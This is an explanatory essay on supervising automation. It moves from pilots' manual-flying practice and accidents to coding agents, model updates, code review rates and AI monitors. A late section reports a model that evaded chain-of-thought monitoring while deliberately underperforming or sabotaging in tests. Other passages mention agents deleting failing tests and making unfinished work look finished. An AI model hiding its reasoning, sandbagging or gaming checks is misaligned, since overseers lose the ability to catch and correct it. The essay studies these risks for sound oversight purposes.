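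That result fits poorly with Leveson's statement. If monitoring had eroded those pilots' skills, it had left their confidence largely intact. A pilot who never flies by hand gets no evidence that their skill has declined. Manual practice might lower such a pilot's confidence, which would be an improvement, because practice is valuable for making confidence accurate. "Preserving" confidence applies only to a supervisor who has become too timid.

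Some pilots may also be timid about flying manually. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (Halldale, 2025), a report in the aviation training press, covers a survey of airline training managers by International Development of Technology. One respondent wrote that less experienced pilots practise hand flying less than experienced ones do. Others wrote that pilots avoid it because the airline's monitoring of flight data might flag their deviations. A pilot who avoids practice because of low confidence then has no way to build that confidence. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence consists of managers' comments about pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers), which don't show how common it is.

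The evidence for Lee and Moray's rule also comes from a narrow setting. People running a simulated juice plant risk nothing by switching to manual, while a pilot may worry about passengers, colleagues and the flight recorder. Findings from this kind of experiment have also not always been replicated. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's study of a simulated pasteuriser. The original study had found that trust rests first on faith in the machine, but in the repeat faith was not the best predictor of trust. This result does not bear directly on the comparison of trust with self-confidence, but it is a reason to treat Lee and Moray's rule as a tendency.

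### Ten minutes of manual control

If manual work keeps a supervisor familiar with the process, briefly handing back a task might help even on the same day. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. The tasks were much like those in the engine-monitoring experiments that Gawron summarises, with automation checking the engines and people watching for its failures.

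For the first 40 minutes, all participants caught few of the failures. In the middle of the second session, the researchers had one group do the engine task by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly got the task back, and the remaining participants never did. Afterward, both groups that had received the task caught significantly more failures than before.

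People chosen for poor performance tend to improve anyway, because some of them were merely unlucky. That cannot explain the improvement in the first group, where everyone took the task back. It is less clear how the ten minutes helped them. They may have learned how the engine readings normally behave, or they may have started looking at the gauges again and kept up the habit for a while. The second explanation seems more likely to me only if the effect wears off, and a 90-minute experiment is too short to reveal much about that.

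A benefit that faded within hours would point to habit, and one that lasted for weeks would point to knowledge.

Short spells of automation seem to do little harm to manual performance. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, switched tasks between 24 non-pilots and a computer, and found no drop in performance when people resumed manual control. The supervisor of the tank could therefore hold the level by hand for ten minutes of each shift and leave the rest to the controller. This carries little risk where the process is slow and errors are easy to reverse.

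### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's 2014 accident report describes a crew that misunderstood the autothrottle and had little practice at the kind of approach they had to fly.

The radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew made a visual approach in clear weather. The captain at the controls was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and while trying to descend he selected a mode that made the automation start climbing towards a higher altitude set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this put the autothrottle into "hold", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer controls the speed.

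The captain believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, before the crew tried to climb away, and by then they were too low to do so. Like the crew of the Turkish Airlines 737 at Amsterdam, they expected the autothrottle to add power when it would not.

The NTSB's list of causes included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor management of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away. It faulted Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for not explaining the autothrottle adequately. It also criticised Asiana's preference for full use of automation. It suggested that if the captain had done more hand flying, he might have noticed the falling speed and added power himself. He had told investigators he found the prospect of a visual approach stressful.

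The accident fits the argument for manual practice, but we can't tell from it how much practice would have helped. The captain might have landed safely despite rusty skills by knowing about "hold", or without that knowledge by checking the airspeed every few seconds. The NTSB also cited fatigue and the instructor's supervision as contributing factors. Ebbatson's thesis makes a role for practice more plausible, since the clearest benefit of recent hand flying was better speed control on the approach.

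### Endoscopists and programmers

Colonoscopy offers a test outside aviation. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened at four Polish centres when doctors who used AI worked without it.

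Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced and had steered the camera by hand throughout. If they lost anything, it was the habit of searching the picture carefully, which resembles the thinking skills that Casner and colleagues found weak.

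The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The later patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers' adjustments missed. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experts to lose a skill. A change in effort or attention could appear that quickly, and might disappear as quickly once doctors knew about it.

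Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on whether people acquire a skill in the first place. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and those without it 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly sooner.

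Developers who asked the assistant for explanations or put conceptual questions to it did much better in the quiz than those who handed over the whole task. They chose how to use it, though, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. A quiz taken right after one short session is also weak evidence of what people will know after a year in the job. Even so, random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. The results from pilots are more reassuring, but those pilots kept their hand skills because they had learned them thoroughly before automation took over. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less of that early training.

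### What practice costs

Ebbatson's thesis opens with an accident that happened because a crew chose to practise flying an approach by hand. The pilots were returning an Airbus A321 to East Midlands airport in England in good weather. They had not selected approach mode, so the flight director gave no command to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly high. They switched off the flight director and continued the approach. The pilot could not steady the aircraft, its speed fell too far, and the tail hit the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators judged his manual flying inadequate.

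An opponent of manual practice can say that the autopilot would have landed the aircraft safely. A supporter can say that a pilot who could not manage this in good weather needed to find out before the autopilot failed in bad weather. Both are right, and the choice between them depends on how the risks compare. Practice reduces the total risk when:

extra risk per practice approach × number of practice approaches < number of real takeovers × reduction in risk at each

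Suppose a pilot practises on 20 approaches a year and has to take over from the automation in earnest once in ten years, and that practice cuts the chance of an accident during that takeover from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Practice then lowers the yearly risk of an accident by 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005, which justifies an extra risk of at most 1 in 40,000 on each practice approach. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why an airline would want pilots to practise in clear weather and light traffic, where the extra risk is smallest. The case for practice also weakens as automation becomes more reliable, unless rarer failures are harder to handle.

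Automation's good safety record is therefore not a reason to avoid manual practice on a small share of flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, credits automation with a substantial improvement in safety but warns that continuous use could leave pilots less able to handle the aircraft themselves.

### What regulators recommend

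The non-binding bulletin, dated 23 June 2025, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It advises them to decide when practice is appropriate by considering factors such as workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience, and to monitor their flight data for signs that the policy is causing problems. EASA's register listed no replacement for the bulletin in June 2026.

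The FAA, the American regulator, goes somewhat further. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that an airline's policy should identify opportunities to do so on ordinary flights. This too is non-binding guidance, and the FAA still listed it as active in October 2025. A working paper submitted to the assembly of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, repeats the recommendation almost word for word. EASA comments that the FAA document allows for extensive manual flight in normal operations, and asks for a careful assessment first.

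EASA reports that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain altitude. Halldale's survey suggests that a permissive policy may not be enough to get pilots to practise, because fear of flight-data monitoring makes some of them reluctant. EASA wants airlines to use the same monitoring data to adjust their policies.

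Airlines could avoid the risk by moving all practice to simulators. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that even computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills, and a simulator is the only sensible place to practise with false airspeed readings. In Halldale's report, Sunjoo Advani, who heads the firm behind the survey, objects that simulators are too forgiving because they lack real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. He thinks pilots build confidence mainly on real flights. Only 17 per cent of the airlines surveyed relied on simulators alone, but this shows what training managers prefer, and Advani does not compare pilots trained in the two ways.

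The choice of failures pilots rehearse in a simulator may matter more than the simulator's realism. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three faults no better than those who hadn't. The groups had only seven and nine pilots, but Casner and colleagues suggest the practice didn't help because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. A pilot can learn to recognise those without getting better at working out an unfamiliar one.

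Flying by hand on routine airline flights has a similar limitation if the computer still calculates where to fly. Pilots who steer wherever the flight director points are practising the skill that lasts best, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps even their instrument scanning sharp. To practise navigation, a pilot could leave the autopilot on and work out the next heading and the start of the descent before looking at the computer's answer. The tank's supervisor could similarly predict the inflow at the start of each shift and then read the meter. Neither exercise puts anything at risk, but a supervisor who never touches the valve will still not know how it feels to run the tank without the controller.

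## Supervising AI systems that were trained, not programmed

An operator can ask the engineer who wrote the rules for the water tank's controller what it will do, but nobody wrote the rules of a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Coding agents are a useful example because engineers now routinely supervise them. A coding agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Given an engineer's request, the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it reports that the job is done.

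The earlier terms fit this case fairly well:

| | Water tank | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | Water level | Codebase |
| Automated controller | Inflow controller | Coding agent |
| Supervisor | Operator | Engineer |
| Goal | Setpoint | Request |
| Control actions | Changes to the inflow | Edits and commands |
| Feedback | Level sensor | Test results and error messages |
| Independent reading | Glass tube | Tests the agent did not write |

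In some respects a codebase is easier to supervise than a tank. It mostly stays the same when nobody is working on it, and engineers can undo most edits because they keep earlier versions. The hard part is the dynamics, because an engineer has to know how a change in one file will affect the program elsewhere, and a large codebase may have thousands of files.

A supervisor can easily lose independent readings. An agent that adds a feature often also writes the tests for it. If the agent misread the request, its tests may contain the same mistake and pass. Leveson's rule is that people cannot monitor automation using information that depends on it. The rule applies to these tests as much as to a level sensor.

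### Why a coding agent is hard to predict

Part of a coding agent is ordinary software with written rules. For example, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An engineer can learn this rule the way a pilot learns an autopilot mode. The language model inside the agent is harder to learn, for four reasons.

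The first is that a supervisor cannot look up how such a system will behave. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who say that designers do not express the system's behaviour in program code, and that nobody can yet work it out by examining the code and the system's huge number of tuned parameters. Rushby's search for mode confusion therefore has no description of the system's behaviour to start from.

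The same request can also produce different results on different days, because these systems usually choose at random among likely continuations of a text. The engineer can then learn only how often the agent succeeds. That takes more experience than people might expect. After *n* successes and no failures on similar tasks, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record (at 95 per cent confidence) is:

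highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty straight successes leave room for a failure rate of 14 per cent, and 100 leave room for 3 per cent.

The formula assumes that the tasks are alike, but tasks that seem alike to a person may not be equally difficult for the system. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example from Llama-2, an older language model, which correctly tracked footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. This behavior falls far short of Leveson's standard of consistency for automation.

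Finally, the supplier keeps replacing the AI model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers used Claude Code. Anthropic released three new models between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company's usage logs did not record which one a developer was using. An engineer's knowledge of the agent from August might have been out of date by late December.

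### Learning where an AI goes wrong, and relearning it

People can learn when a controller is likely to be wrong without knowing its rules, if its errors follow a pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a certain answer and neither gain nor lose money. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn the task itself, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin might, for instance, be wrong about every blue square.

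Workers found Marvin's errors easier to learn when fewer features defined them and when chance played no part. A language model's errors may depend on many features and vary from one attempt to the next, which would make them harder for a supervisor to learn.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers updated Marvin from 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. For some workers the new version made no errors on objects that the old one had got right. For others it did. The payoffs show how much an outdated model of the controller could cost. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects that the worker has learned to trust:

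| Worker's habit | Marvin's accuracy | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0 cents |
| Accepts exactly where the old version is right | 80% | 3.2 cents |
| Keeps that habit after the worst-case update | 85% | 0.2 cents |
| Accepts exactly where the new version is right | 85% | 3.4 cents |

The better version can add at most 0.2 cents an object, while a worker who doesn't notice the change can lose 3 cents. As this suggests, workers whose update introduced new errors scored lower than they would have without the update, until they relearned where Marvin makes mistakes, while workers whose update introduced no new errors scored higher.

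Marvin's workers found out immediately whether each decision was right. An engineer may not discover a flaw in the code for weeks, so relearning would probably take longer. But an engineer can read the code before accepting it, whereas the workers could not look inside the objects.

To find out whether real updates break expectations in this way, Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. They measured the compatibility of the two versions:

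compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The new versions were more accurate in every test, but their compatibility ranged from 0.40, for a program that predicted deaths in hospital, to 0.76. An increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is an extreme update, and these programs were far simpler than a language model. The remedy tested, an extra penalty during training for each new error, improved compatibility at first with little loss of accuracy.

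Engineers cannot retrain a supplier's model, but they can run a similar check. Suppose a team keeps 40 past tasks, of which the old version completed 36. The new version completes 37, including the four that used to fail. The total is up by one, but three tasks that the team had learned to hand over now fail, so compatibility is 33/36, or 0.92. The team should look at those three before treating the new version as an improvement. Because the model's output varies, the team also needs to run each task several times to tell a lasting change from a chance failure.

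### What people conclude from a few answers

Nobody can try an agent on everything, so supervisors have to generalise. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise. When they did, their revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. According to its predictions, people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one.

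Such generalisations can make a more capable system less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the user gives it equal numbers of each kind, the second model is right two-thirds of the time, while the first is always right.

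Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. GPT-4, the strongest model, came first when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, a weighting that represents a user who relies on the model only when almost certain it is right. But the differences under that weighting were tiny, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores also used BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. The calculus example is more convincing than the ranking, and newer models may have different strengths and weaknesses.

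An engineer can also ask a coding agent, unlike an autopilot, what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, which were among the questions Wiener's pilots wanted answered. The agent's fluent answers help only if they let people tell good work from bad. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The explanations did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

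Steyvers and colleagues measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The controller therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the person reading the explanation.

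Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and accuracy was only 50 to 55 per cent. The participants also mostly lacked expert knowledge. An engineer reading code in a familiar language has more knowledge to draw on, but one who asks an agent for help in an unfamiliar language is in much the same position as these participants.

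### Evidence from inside the model

One way to help the supervisor is to pass on the model's internal probability. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had explanations begin with phrases such as "I am not sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. The researchers then simulated a matched display by selecting, from the responses they had already collected, those in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a person which answer is right, and the matched wording didn't improve the answers that participants chose for themselves.

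Internal probabilities are also an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements on factual questions and finds that scores on the same measure cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. An engineer who used such a signal would have to choose between discarding a lot of good work and letting many errors through.

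Interpretability researchers try to learn more than a probability by identifying what the patterns of activity inside a model represent. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell in which a model's internal state could be used to distinguish true statements from lies. Like the line that shows which height an autothrottle is using, such a reading could reveal a false assumption to a supervisor before it leads to a bad action. It would also not depend on the agent's account of itself.

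The field has not yet given supervisors rules they can learn. Bodkin and colleagues propose strict oral examinations for people who build AI systems, but even they do not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

Written reasoning is easier to use. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. If an engineer reads that an agent plans to delete a test because it keeps failing, the engineer learns both what the agent plans to do and why. But the text may leave out something important.

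OpenAI's reports on its own models suggest that this weakness is growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it avoided detection while deliberately underperforming or carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed, not how often it evades monitoring in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning.

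OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The two findings are hard to interpret together. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more, and to the extent that a monitor relies on written reasoning, the count alone is not enough to tell which. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

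Future AI designs could leave supervisors less of a model's reasoning to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing it down. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. The experts did not necessarily think the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

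### How much of the code people still know

An engineer who understood the agent perfectly would still need to know the codebase. Programmers have traditionally learned a codebase by writing it and by reading one another's changes. A programmer submits each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. A study by He and colleagues followed this process at one company over 28 months, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

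They reached the target, but only in the tenth month. By then the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, and their total number had risen to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the changes work out roughly like this:

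| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a human reviewer's comment | 61 | 245 |
| With no human review at all | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. But the codebase was changing three times as fast, so the number of changes that nobody had reviewed rose about ninefold. When a process speeds up, a supervisor's model of it can go out of date even if the supervisor works as hard as ever.

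These counts are an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer may read carefully and approve without comment, and an engineer who has spent a morning directing an agent may know the resulting code well. He and colleagues also see evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But the rate of reversals, like the tank's level, can hold steady while a problem grows, and He and colleagues warn that such measures miss undetected defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

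The company was an enthusiastic adopter with no limit on its spending on these tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. Studies of public open-source projects have found similar results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with no ownership of the code, who were the least likely to know the codebase, went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true when people worked without AI.

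When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them more effort. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion, though they went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more rounds.

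*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives some idea of how this feels. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. One engineer said that when debugging by hand "you're building a model of how the system works", and that this happened much less now that Claude could go straight to the problem. Others feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, which the company calls a "paradox of supervision". The answers were not anonymous and the respondents' employer sells Claude, which would normally push them towards praise. This makes their complaints more credible, but not more representative.

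Forty-two per cent of respondents to the same survey used Claude every day to understand code. An agent that explains a codebase may teach an engineer faster than hours of reading would, and the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations learned more than those who handed over the task. The explanation still comes from the system the engineer is supervising, but the engineer can check it with little effort by predicting what the program will do in an unusual case and then running it.

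By 2026 some people at the leading laboratories had largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, a human supervises and approves such work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require that person to understand it.

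As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If nobody on the team can explain some key part, work on it stops until somebody can. This measures a supervisor's model of the process much more directly than counting reviews does. Staff who expect an audit may also check more carefully, and Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment on people who felt accountable for their decisions as evidence. But people can explain a design well without having an equally good model of it, so auditors could ask contributors to predict what will break if they remove a particular component, and then remove it in a test copy.

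### Using another AI as the monitor

If people cannot read everything, another AI could read it for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have Astra operate tools, and it has a similar system for its own staff. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon", also quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that they now have no choice but to ask a second Astra to read what the first produced.

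An AI monitor does not get bored, which removes Bainbridge's main objection to human ones. But the engineer now has a second learned controller to understand, and needs to know which errors it misses. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10 per cent of its changes and the monitor misses 20 per cent of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 2 per cent of changes contain one that gets through. Now suppose that the agent and the monitor have learned from similar data, and that half of the agent's errors are of a kind the monitor never detects:

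errors that get through = 10% × (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20%) = 6%

One monitor lets through three times as many errors as another with the same advertised success rate on ordinary errors. The supervisor cannot see this difference in the monitor's reports, because missed errors do not appear there.

False alarms are the opposite problem. If one change in 100 has a serious flaw, and a monitor flags 80 per cent of flawed changes and 5 per cent of sound ones, then out of 1,000 changes it flags 8 flawed ones and about 50 sound ones. Only about one flag in seven is correct, and an engineer who has dismissed six in a row may well dismiss the next, which is the same "incredulity response" that Leveson describes.

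Teams can learn a monitor's blind spots by planting known flaws in a test copy of the code and counting how many the monitor reports. The flaws have to resemble the agent's real errors, including subtle ones, or the monitor will seem more reliable than it is. Teams also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the agent or the monitor.

The engineer learns nothing about the code from an error-free report, however well the monitor works. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption in which people manage agents only "by exception", a habit Leveson warned against in control rooms. An AI monitor can reasonably replace human reviewers for catching defects, but those reviewers also learned how the program had changed. Somebody has to learn this another way, perhaps by reading a random sample of the changes that the monitor has passed.

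### Judging only the results

Perhaps the engineer needs neither model. An engineer could judge an agent by whether the program works, just as the owner of a thermostat judges it by whether the room is warm. Many already do so for some tasks. Anthropic's staff said that they mostly hand over work that is low-stakes or easy to check. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". For example, an engineer can see at a glance that a chart looks wrong without knowing how the agent drew it.

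More than half of those surveyed in August 2025 nevertheless said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of their work. That share has probably changed since. In Anthropic's transcripts from the six months before the survey, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input had already risen from about 10 to 21 on average.

Its later field data suggest that users watch individual actions less as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. The longest sessions nearly doubled in length within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that experienced users do not intervene much more often. These too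 are a company's figures about its own product, and they have more than one possible explanation. Users may have learned to judge accurately when the agent needs help, or they may have tired of approving actions. Anthropic notes that some were probably changing a default setting they disliked. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether experienced users step in at the right moments.

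Whether judging by results is sensible for a given task depends on what a missed flaw would cost:

expected loss per change = share of changes with a flaw × share of flaws that the check misses × cost of a missed flaw

Suppose one change in ten has a flaw and the tests catch nine flaws out of ten. Then one change in 100 has a flaw that the tests miss. If the code is a throwaway script and a flaw wastes an hour, the expected loss is 36 seconds per change, so reading the code isn't worth the time. If the code handles customers' bills and a flaw takes 500 hours to fix, the expected loss is 5 hours per change. An engineer who can read the change in an hour and catch half of the remaining flaws spends that hour to save an expected 2.5 hours.

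The calculation depends on the share of flaws that the check misses, which is the number engineers are least likely to know. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and Bodkin and colleagues list ways AI systems have made unfinished work look finished. A security hole can pass every test and go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. A security engineer at Anthropic said that Claude had once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way". Seeing the danger took experience, and the immediate results would not have revealed it.

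Some failures also cannot be undone. Version control can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or restore customer data that nobody had copied. Bodkin and colleagues give a case from AI development, where agents help to write the code that trains the next model. A flaw in that code can end up in the trained model, and the developers may be unable to detect it. If they do detect it, they may have to train the model again. For work like this, an engineer needs to understand the change before running it, because judging it by its result is too late.
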